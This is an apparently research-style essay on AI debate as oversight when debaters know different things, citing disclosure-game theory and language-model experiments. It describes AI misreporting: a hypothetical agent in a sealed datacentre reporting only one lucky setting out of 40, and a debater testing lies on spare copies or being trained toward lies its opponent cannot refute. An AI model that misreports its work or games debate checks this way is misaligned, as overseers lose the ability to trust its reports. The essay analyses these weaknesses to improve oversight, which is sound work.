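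*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) relaxes the requirements further. Its speakers are informed and take turns, but can prove only some of what they know. The judge may know very little about their preferences or strategies. If it knows only that their preferences conflict, it can still reach the full truth with surprisingly little proof, because one of the speakers will always want to correct a mistaken inference. Suppose the bridge's grade is 40. Bob will show the report if the judge thinks the grade is 70, and Alice will show it if the judge thinks the grade is 20. The judge doesn't have to draw sophisticated inferences from silence, but the speaker who would gain from a correction has to know that the judge is wrong and have proof to present.

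### When silence may mean ignorance

Now suppose that Alice has the report only with probability q, and the judge can't tell whether she has it. Her silence may mean that the grade is bad or that she doesn't have the report. In the lecture slides *Disclosure models*, Jiang (2025) explains that investors give a silent company manager some benefit of the doubt, so managers whose news is bad enough can withhold it.

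The bridge makes it possible to calculate how much Alice can hide. Let t be the judge's estimate when she is silent. She shows any grade above t and hides the rest. The judge's estimate is right on average if it equals the average grade across all the silent cases:

t = [(1 − q) · 50 + q · (t/100) · (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q · (t/100)]

The solution is t = 100 · √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

If Alice always has the report, t is 0 and everything unravels as before. If she has it three times in four, t is 33⅓, and she is silent half the time. In half of those silent cases she has no report, and the average grade is 50. In the other half she is hiding a grade that averages 16⅔. The judge can't tell these cases apart, so the judge uses the overall average of 33⅓ for both.

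Even if Alice has the report 99% of the time, the judge's small doubt about whether she has it lets her hide the worst 9% of grades. The judge's scepticism also does harm in the other 1% of cases, when she has no report and the judge rates the bridge at about 9 instead of 50. A judge who assumed that silent debaters were hiding something would similarly penalise an honest debater who lacked the information.

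Bob's contribution depends on when he has the report. Suppose he wants a low estimate and has the report exactly when Alice does, three times in four. Alice now shows every grade above the judge's default estimate of 50, and Bob shows every grade below it. If both are silent, neither has the report, so the judge can correctly estimate 50. If Bob never has the report, he adds nothing, and Alice goes back to hiding grades below 33⅓.

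If Alice and Bob each have the report three times in four, independently of each other, at least one of them has it in 15 cases out of 16. The judge sees it in only 12. In the other three, only one debater has the report, and that debater hides it because the grade is unwelcome. The judge's estimate after silence is still 50, which is right on average because Alice hides low grades as often as Bob hides high ones. But in those three cases the estimate is wrong for the particular bridge, even though one of the debaters knows its grade.

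When one side is more likely to have the evidence, the judge should hold that side's silence against it. Lawyers call this placing the burden of proof. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who listens to two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Listening to the parties was strictly better, even if the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were, and Shin attributed this to the arbitrator being able to allocate the burden of proof effectively. This is a better argument for debate between unequally informed parties than the complexity results provide, since it doesn't require both sides to know everything.

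To place the burden of proof correctly, the judge must know who is likely to have the evidence. If Alice has the inspection report three times in four and Bob never has it, the burden belongs on her, and her silence should lower the estimate from 50 to 33⅓. A judge who believed that the two always had the same documents would leave the estimate at 50. Alice would then hide every grade below 50. The true average when she is silent would be 35, so the judge's mistake would gain her 15 points on average each time.

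### Which assumptions AI debaters meet

The assumption of opposed interests in these models carries over well to AI debate. Two AI debaters with a zero-sum reward have more fully opposed interests than the parties in most lawsuits, who may both want to settle or save on costs. Developers can also hide messages from either debater when a protocol requires it. The assumption of unlimited computing power doesn't carry over, and neither does the assumption that both sides already know everything relevant.

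The ban on forgery carries over to AI debate only for exhibits, and most of a debate consists of other claims. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two perfectly informed opponents who can misreport, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The decision maker can learn everything only in equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs. With modest restrictions on those beliefs, there is essentially one equilibrium, in which the decision maker learns only part of the truth. Equal and complete knowledge, even combined with opposite interests, therefore does not ensure that the decision maker learns the whole truth when lying is penalized but still possible.

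Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when showing verifiable evidence is costly, one sender may reveal less because another is expected to reveal more, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off. Showing evidence is costly in this sense for debaters who have only a few short turns, because each piece of evidence takes the place of another argument. The effect reverses when concealing or falsifying information is costly, because each sender then has more reason to be open if the other is. The effect of adding a debater therefore depends on the debate's rules and penalties.

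In a debate between AI copies, the judge can know who is informed when the information comes from documents, but not when it comes from memory. A developer can log every file and search result that enters a debater's context, which is more than a court usually knows about a witness. The judge could use the log to place the burden of proof on the debater who had the relevant file. The log doesn't show which facts a copy will recall from its weights. If two copies each recall a fact in three out of four independently sampled answers, they are like Alice and Bob with independent chances of having the inspection report, and at least one of them recalls the fact in 15 out of 16 debates. If the fact is equally likely to help either side, and a debater keeps quiet when only it recalls the fact and the fact hurts its case, the judge hears the fact in only 12 out of 16.

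## How random sampling makes copies say and recall different things

Two copies that sample separately can recall different facts from the same weights, because one randomly chosen early token can change everything a copy writes afterwards.

### How identical copies drift apart

For a prompt *c*, the probability of an output *y* with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is

p(*y* | *c*) = p(y₁ | *c*) · p(y₂ | *c*, y₁) · p(y₃ | *c*, y₁, y₂) · …

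After the first token, each token's probability depends on the tokens already drawn. Suppose Alice and Bob have both written "The main problem with Bali is the", and the model gives "passport" a probability of 0.6 and "heat" a probability of 0.3. If Alice draws "passport" and Bob draws "heat", her next sentence will probably be about application forms and his about air conditioning, and their outputs will tend to diverge further from there. Even if the copies had a 99% chance of drawing the same token at each step, their outputs would still match after 100 tokens only 37% of the time, and after 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Many of these differences affect only the wording, but some determine whether a copy mentions a fact at all.

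Even when the model always picks the most probable token, its outputs can differ between runs because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three-digit rounding, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, and that the tiny resulting error can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, and found that using 32-bit numbers almost eliminates the problem. This matters little for debate because debaters who argue for opposite answers have different instructions and would diverge anyway.

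### Reasoning that the opponent never reads

If a debate shows only the finished statements, the reasoning each copy writes before answering is private. This reasoning may contain plans and discarded arguments, and it affects which facts the copy can recall.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared models with their reasoning switched on and off, which kept the weights the same. Most of the questions were simple factual ones that need no chain of logic, but reasoning still raised the share that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

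Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The content of the reasoning mattered more. The model tended to write down related facts, which made the answer easier to retrieve. When the researchers extracted these facts, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off, it recovered most of the benefit.

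Alice may therefore recall the two-week passport service because her reasoning happened to mention fees for urgent applications, while Bob doesn't recall it because his reasoning was about beaches. Copies can also form different false beliefs. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning containing an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer, so one copy may sincerely argue for something the other has no reason to believe.

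### How many attempts it takes to recall a fact

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer contains the fact that refutes Alice's claim. If Bob samples k answers independently, all of them miss the fact with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01 and ten samples, this is about 10%. With p = 0.001, it is about 63% for 1,000 samples, and Bob would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

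Unequal sampling can therefore create private information between identical models. If p is 0.001, and Alice draws 1,000 samples before the debate while Bob draws ten, she has a 63% chance of finding the fact and he has a 1% chance. If the fact appears only once in her 1,000 samples, she can also infer that Bob will probably miss it.

The formula applies to one fact at a time, and p varies greatly between facts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied how this variation affects averages, using repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average across problems improved much more slowly because a few problems had a tiny p and stayed unsolved. For example, ten samples miss about 0.1% of facts if p is 0.5 for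 every fact, but 9% if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though the average p is the same.

When enough facts have a tiny p, the average failure rate after k samples shrinks only in proportion to k^(−α) for large k, where α is a constant. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. If α were 0.3, Bob would need about ten times as many samples to halve his failure rate.

### Facts that a model holds but does not say

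For some facts, p is so small that sampling is practically useless, even though the weights seem to contain the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and generated one more by taking the most probable token at each step. If the dataset's correct answer was not among these, they added it.

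They measured knowledge by comparing every correct answer on the list with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scored higher. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it true. Another came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average than the best scores based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

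For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 0.01. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never produced "Volvo Buses", which the classifier ranked first.

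The classifier was trained separately, so it may have measured something other than the model's knowledge. If anything, its training should have biased it against answers that the model rarely writes, because its examples of correct answers were all the model's own first choices. That makes the finding more convincing. But Bob has no such classifier during a debate, so a fact that only a classifier can read from his activations doesn't help him refute anything.

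Bob also has to recognise the right fact when it appears. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for about 44% of the questions, but choosing the sample with the highest classifier score gave the right answer for only 23.7% of them. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer for 21.2%.

Later work found a similar gap in much larger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it.

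Gemini-3-Pro encoded nearly as many facts from obscure pages (94.5%) as from popular ones (99.5%), but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Most models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the text presented the fact. For example, a model might correctly answer where a band first played but fail to name the band when given the place.

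### Whether a liar can aim at the gaps

How much these lapses help a dishonest debater depends on whether they recur. Suppose Alice can choose from 100 lies, and Bob fails to refute 10% of them on average. If his lapses are redrawn in every debate, each lie has a 10% chance of succeeding whenever she tells it. Having 100 lies then doesn't help Alice, because they are all equally likely to succeed and she has to choose one before Bob's reply is sampled.

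Alternatively, Bob's lapses might be stable, so that he never refutes ten of the lies and always refutes the other 90. Alice still succeeds 10% of the time if she picks a lie at random, but she succeeds every time if she finds out which ten he misses. A test that measured only Bob's average failure rate would give 10% whether his lapses were random or stable.

Lapses that vary randomly from game to game can look exploitable if an experimenter lets the liar choose its lie after the results are in. If each of nine lies has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 61% of the time. Irving and colleagues corrected for this in their experiment with handwritten digits. They played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won if any of the nine lies won. The search for good moves involved chance, so the liar benefited from having nine attempts. Averaging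 three games for each lie reduced this advantage, and the honest debater's win rate rose from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four.

Alice can't easily exploit Bob's stable lapses, because she is a copy of him and has them too. If neither can recall the expedited passport service, Alice doesn't know that her objection to Bali has an answer. If she raises it in good faith, the judge will still reject Bali for a bad reason, so the debate fails even though the debaters have equal knowledge.

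Alice can deliberately exploit a stable lapse only if she knows the missing fact or can simulate Bob. She might know the fact because she found it in a document or drew far more samples than Bob did. To simulate him, she can try her lies on another copy and keep one that the copy fails to refute, which doesn't require her to know the refutation.

Training could also lead Alice to such lies without any planning on her part. She earns a reward whenever she tells a lie that Bob never refutes and the judge believes, so reinforcement learning makes that lie more common. If the refutation never appears in Bob's samples, he can't learn it in the same way, because reinforcement learning strengthens only the replies that he sometimes produces.

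### The evidence favours stable lapses

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often nine Qwen and Llama models repeated their mistakes on science and trivia questions. For each question that a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

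Fifteen samples are too few to distinguish a fact that never appears from one that rarely does. A fact with p = 0.05 would be missing from all 15 samples 46% of the time. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes the more probable tokens even more likely and so makes repetition more common. The 2025 experiment is stronger evidence because it took 1,000 samples per question, and a fact that appears in none of them probably has a p below 0.003.

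The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest the same thing. In the models trained to reason, reasoning made correct answers both more common and more consistent across samples, so fewer lapses would depend on chance. The smaller Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right every time, so whether they lapsed varied more between samples. Alice can also use the pattern in the remaining failures to search for claims Bob may struggle to refute, without simulating anyone. She can expect him to have more trouble when the refutation is obscure or when he would have to recall it in the reverse of the usual order.

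Some lapses certainly vary from sample to sample, since many facts have a probability of recall well between 0 and 1. But the evidence suggests that a substantial share of lapses recur across samples, and those are the ones a lying debater can target.

All of these experiments used short factual questions. In a debate, Bob also hears Alice's claim, and models recognise facts better than they recall them. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the reversed questions were no harder than the others, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. If Alice says that BMW makes the Volvo B58, Bob may notice the mistake even if he would have made it when answering alone. But if she says that a passport will arrive too late and doesn't mention the expedited service, Bob has to recall it himself. Stable lapses are therefore probably most dangerous when Alice's case depends on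 leaving something out.

A different model would help more than another copy, because it makes different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### How well a model predicts another copy of itself

Alice would find the gaps faster if she could predict Bob's replies without running him. Honest debaters need this ability too, since cross-examination relies on one copy predicting the other's answers.

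In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found little sign that models can predict their own behavior. They tested 12 models, some both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each of many exam subjects. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

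Across all the evaluations, the correlation between the rates models predicted for themselves and their actual rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so they seemed to be relying on a general idea of how AI systems behave. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller ones.

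Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reported more favourable results on narrower tasks. In one, a model had to predict, without reasoning first, the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in its answer to a prompt. The models were right 38% to 60% of the time. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. GPT-5.2 could also partly predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning, and its predictions were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. In another task, a model wrote ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy guessed the word more than 90% of the time. Nearly every model did well at this, however, so the result may mainly show that the clues were good.

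The two sets of results are compatible because naming a word in one's answer to a given prompt is a different task from estimating how often one behaves a certain way across many situations. Predicting whether Bob will recall a particular refutation partly resembles each task. It concerns a single prompt, but the answer is a probability and depends on reasoning that Bob hasn't yet written.

Researchers disagree about whether models have any special access to themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no clear evidence of it in judgments about grammar. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests it examined, a simple classifier that sees only the model's input can match the model's reports about itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour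 more than explanations from other models do, even when those models are stronger. According to the review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one proposed explanation is that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself.

That dispute matters less for debate than for theories of introspection, since Bob is as similar to Alice as a model can be. Similarity alone can help copies act together. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites experiments by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. But debate requires accurate predictions of specific answers, and predicting a word correctly 38% to 60% of the time falls far short of knowing everything the other copy would say.

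Alice doesn't have to rely on introspection if she can run extra copies. She could test 100 lies in 20 short runs each. A lie that Bob refutes nine times in ten would almost never survive all 20 runs, while one he refutes one time in ten would survive 12% of the time. The surviving lies are therefore mostly ones he rarely or never refutes. Bob can draw more samples in response, but this does little if p is close to zero. He would need the missing fact in his context, or at least a passage that helps him recall it, as the Wikipedia passages did for facts the models otherwise failed to recall.

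## Facts that only one debater has seen in its context, searches or tool results

When Bob fails to recall a fact, it may still be in his weights, and sampling him again may bring it out. But his weights can't contain a result that a program printed in Alice's context ten minutes ago, so more samples would only produce more guesses. Bob can then catch Alice misreporting the result only if he has another way to check it.

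### A report from a sealed datacentre

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues describes a deployment in which this problem could arise regularly. In the summary published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an AI company keeps one copy of its model in an offline datacentre and sends it research questions. The copy works as an agent, using the datacentre's computers freely for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and replacing one to two weeks of human labour in that time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

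Before the company uses the paper, a "checker" version of the model debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The company runs this debate n times and uses the paper only if the paper passes every time. The model also debates the agent's individual actions, and the company keeps training the model on the results. UK AISI wants these checks to catch sabotage, such as faked data, misleading experiments or bugged code.

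Suppose the question is whether a new training method makes a model more accurate. Alice, the agent, tries the method with 40 settings, which take 18 minutes each and fill the 12 hours. The method has no effect, but each setting has a 5% chance of looking like a clear success by luck. If the settings are independent, the probability that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Setting 23 looks successful, so Alice reports it and leaves out the other 39. Bob, a fresh copy of the same model, has to attack her report in front of a judge.

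Repeating the debate protects against Bob's random lapses. But if he has only the report, and it contains no sign of the other 39 settings, his chance is close to zero each time, so ten debates are hardly better than one.

### What Bob can check

Bob's prospects depend on what he can get access to besides Alice's statements.

| What Bob can do | What he can show | What he may still miss |
|---|---|---|
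| Repeat the run or search | Setting 23 usually fails when somebody tries it again | Results that have changed since Alice saw them |
| Inspect a complete log | The other 39 settings failed | A decisive entry buried in a long log |
| Inspect a summary that Alice wrote | Contradictions and weak reasoning in the summary | Anything she left out |
| None of these | Nothing beyond his own doubts | Any lie that sounds plausible |

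Repeating the experiment is the most powerful check, because Bob doesn't need to know what Alice did. He can run setting 23 again in 18 minutes, and it will look successful only one time in 20. But he needs her code and data, and a computer. The judge also needs a reason to trust his result over hers, such as a record made by software that neither debater controls. A failed repetition doesn't prove that Alice lied, since an honest researcher who had tried only setting 23 could have been lucky. If her experiment had been a single 12-hour run, Bob would need another 12 hours to repeat it.

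Bob can often repeat a search with much less effort. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) can cite their sources with web links, and the judge is told to question how well those sources support their claims. If Bob can open Alice's link, he can read what she read, unless the page has changed. Search engines also reorder their results, so even an hour later he may find something different and be unable to show what she saw.

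If Bob has a complete log and finds the right lines, he can point the judge to the 39 failures, like the debater in the earlier example who could read the test log. Finding those lines gets harder as agents work for longer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) notes that an agent's activity can be too long and complex for its users to follow, and *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) argues that explaining why an agent failed requires searching its log for the relevant evidence.

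AI models often search such records badly. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI judges that could review an agent's actions and screenshots. Of all the types of failure, they were worst at identifying harmful side effects. A judge could see that the agent had produced the requested output but miss the action that made the run unacceptable. A debater rewarded for finding faults might search harder than these judges, which had no opponent to beat. But Alice would still have an advantage, because she may already know which entry would ruin her case.

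Even a complete log may not record everything that happened. *AgentHorizon*, for example, provided screenshots and lists of actions, but not the full state of the applications the agent was using. If an action silently changed a file that no screenshot showed, Bob could read the whole log without learning of the change.

If Bob has only Alice's summary, he can check her arithmetic and criticise her experimental design. He may wonder why she chose setting 23 and ask how many others she tried, but if she says "none", he can't refute her. A checker that receives only the research paper is in the same position, because the agent wrote the paper.

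UK AISI recognises part of this problem in a footnote, where it says that debating whether a paper is true or informative may not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading. Alice's report could be entirely true, because setting 23 did produce the result she gives. UK AISI expects that debating the agent's actions during the work would reduce this risk somewhat. But trying each of the 40 settings is reasonable, and the deception lies in reporting only the best result. In the same footnote, UK AISI says that other methods may be needed for errors that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

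Finally, Bob may have nothing to inspect or repeat. The way a developer runs the system can cause this. UK AISI wants to reset the datacentre to make it harder for the agent to coordinate sabotage across several tasks, but the reset also destroys the evidence of the 39 failures unless the company copies the log first. Other observations can never be repeated. If Alice says that a server failed for two seconds at 3 a.m. and nothing recorded it, Bob can't check, however much computing power he has. Even if he was watching the server too, the judge would have only the two debaters' claims to go on, as with the coin that nobody reveals.

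A theoretical result suggests that an uninformed opponent may add little to a debate. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies formal debates in which only one side receives a "witness", meaning information that proves its claim. In the earlier theory that the paper extends, that side announces the witness at the start, so the opponent and the judge have it too. The paper shows that if the witness stays private and the honest opponent needs only modest computing power, the judge can get the same guarantees by talking to a single prover, with no opponent. Intuitively, the judge can do such an opponent's work itself. So if Bob doesn't have the information, he has to be more capable than the judge to contribute anything.

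### Memory and selective searching

The agent that did the work may know less about it than its opponent does. Twelve hours of tool results may not fit in a context window, so an agent may have to save notes and discard the rest. By the end, Alice's notes might contain only "setting 23 works", and she might sincerely defend a result that she would have doubted ten hours earlier. If Bob has the full log, he may know more about her experiment than she does.

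Notes can also carry facts from one task to the next. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that use information from past debates, and argued that this would not change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately. Their argument is about strategy, and the debaters can still know different facts. For example, Alice's notes from last week may contain a measurement that Bob, who has no notes and can't read hers, has never seen.

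Searching creates a similar difficulty even when both debaters use the same search engine. Suppose Alice reads ten pages and cites the two that support her. Bob can open those two, but to find the other eight he has to think of the right search terms. Her citations may help him guess what she left out, but a complete record of her searches would show him.

### In the best-known experiments, both debaters see the source

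The most often cited debate experiments gave both debaters the full source and hid it only from the judge, so they did not test what happens when only one debater has seen a fact. In 2018, Irving and colleagues could not study debaters more capable than people, so they used greater access to information as a substitute for greater intelligence.

In a debate game using handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, both debaters saw the whole image. The right answer won far more often when the debaters chose which pixels the judge saw than when the pixels were random. The table below gives the figures for the version in which the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance.

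The remaining successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that these lies succeeded because the rules let debaters reveal only the white pixels that formed the digit. An honest debater could have disproved a false claim that a digit was an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. The honest debater could see that pixel and knew as much as the liar, but couldn't show the pixel to the judge.

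Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Early debates between humans, limited to one or two turns, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then recruited experienced debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, and let the judge decide when to stop. Both debaters read a science-fiction story of about 6,300 tokens, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The software marked the quotations as genuine, and each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

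Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of these debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters. They measured the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of one model, which was GPT-4 Turbo for the main results. Both copies had the full story and a tool that checked quotations, and each could write reasoning that the other didn't see. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of an argument and had another model choose the best.

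| Experiment | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels | 48.2% | not tested | 85.2% |
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | 59.4% | not tested | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | usually near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

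These are encouraging results for debates between equally informed opponents. They also show that access to a source doesn't guarantee that a debater will use it well. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Those debaters had a short story to search, whereas Bob may have to search a log of 12 hours of work.

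Consultancy gives a rough idea of what would happen if only Alice had read the story, because nobody who has read it can object to what she says. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the judges' errors in human consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A debate in which Bob hadn't read the story might go better than consultancy, since he could still point out weaknesses in Alice's argument. But it might go worse, because a judge who thought Bob had read the story would take his silence as agreement.

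When Khan and colleagues made the AI systems more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates, where an informed opponent could reply, but less accurate in consultancies, where there was no opponent. Training Alice to win against an uninformed Bob might also make judges less accurate, although nobody has shown this.

### What changes when nobody hides a text

Only the judge hasn't read the story, so the debaters might be helping mainly by passing on its contents. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and images, the judge had everything the debaters had. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

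Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended heavily on whether an article was hidden from the judge. When one was, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On text-only questions without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

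Human judges may benefit more. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Neither copy had a privileged source. People picked the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

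The starting figure for debate is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, people did only modestly better than chance. But they improved without anyone hiding a text from them, a result the 2024 experiments with AI judges had rarely shown.

AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from the debaters than the human judges did.

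None of these comparisons shows what happens when the debaters know different things. Whether the judge sees a text affects only the gap in knowledge between the judge and the debaters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) extends the usual experiments by giving AI systems tools, but the purpose is again to create a gap between those systems and the judge.

Work on training has the same limitation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Debate raised Alice's peak accuracy to 74.7%, from 72.6% when she trained against the judge without Bob. Bob couldn't see Alice's private reasoning, but he had the problem and could try to solve it himself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that debate is most needed for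 tasks such as summarising long documents or the work of a coding agent. Bob could not redo such a summary unless he also had the document or the agent's log.

### Experiments that give each side different documents or tools

Some researchers have given AI agents different information on purpose, usually because they wanted the agents to cooperate. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents checked factual claims. One could search a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other could search the live web. Each saw the other's answer but not the documents behind it, and could then search again. If they had not agreed on a well-supported answer after three rounds, a judge with access to both agents' documents decided.

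The researchers compared combinations of tools on four sets of 200 claims, using GPT-4o-mini. On FEVER, a set based on Wikipedia, accuracy was 67.5% when both agents had the Wikipedia collection, 67.0% when both had web search and 73.0% when each had a different tool. Averaged over all four sets, accuracy was 71.0% when the agents had different tools and about 63% when they had the same one.

*Tool-MAD* also tested pairs in which only one agent had a tool. Their average accuracy was 61.1% when that tool was the Wikipedia collection and 55.1% when it was web search, compared with 51.8% when neither agent had a tool. Accuracy was higher still, on average, when both agents had the same tool. These results are weak evidence about dishonest debaters, because the instructions told both agents to reach a consensus on an accurate answer, so neither had any reason to hide what it had found.

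Letting the agents change their search terms after reading each other's answers raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on FEVER, 2.5 on a second dataset and 1.0 on a third, and made no difference on the fourth. This is weak evidence that hearing Alice's claim helps Bob find the documents he needs, because the gains were small and the agents weren't trying to mislead each other.

*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) comes closer to the problem. Its "proponent" agent is told to answer a question from retrieved documents, while its "challenger" starts with only the model's existing knowledge. A judge agent then evaluates their arguments. However, the roles determine where each agent gets its information, and neither agent is told to defend a wrong answer.

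In other systems, differences in what the debaters have seen do not last. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), each agent can choose to search, but it also reads a shared store of knowledge and a shared list of messages before it speaks.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, compared shared and private documents more directly, using 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents. They gave each of three copies of GPT-5.4-mini the most relevant half of a question's documents and divided the rest among them. The copies made forecasts, read one another's reasons and forecast again. They were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% when all three had every document.

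That difference amounts to about eight questions. When the researchers repeated the private-document version three times, the model averaged 76.7%, which leaves a gap of only about one point. Exchanging reasons mattered more, since accuracy fell to 70.4% when the forecasters saw only each other's predictions. Private documents helped only if their holders explained what they had learned, and these forecasters had every incentive to do so. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* warns that misleading private evidence could amplify bias.

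Even cooperative agents often fail to share what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group has enough information to make the right choice but no member does. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts these tasks to language models. Every agent receives some common facts and some that the others lack. The paper compares the group's decision with that of a single agent that has all the facts.

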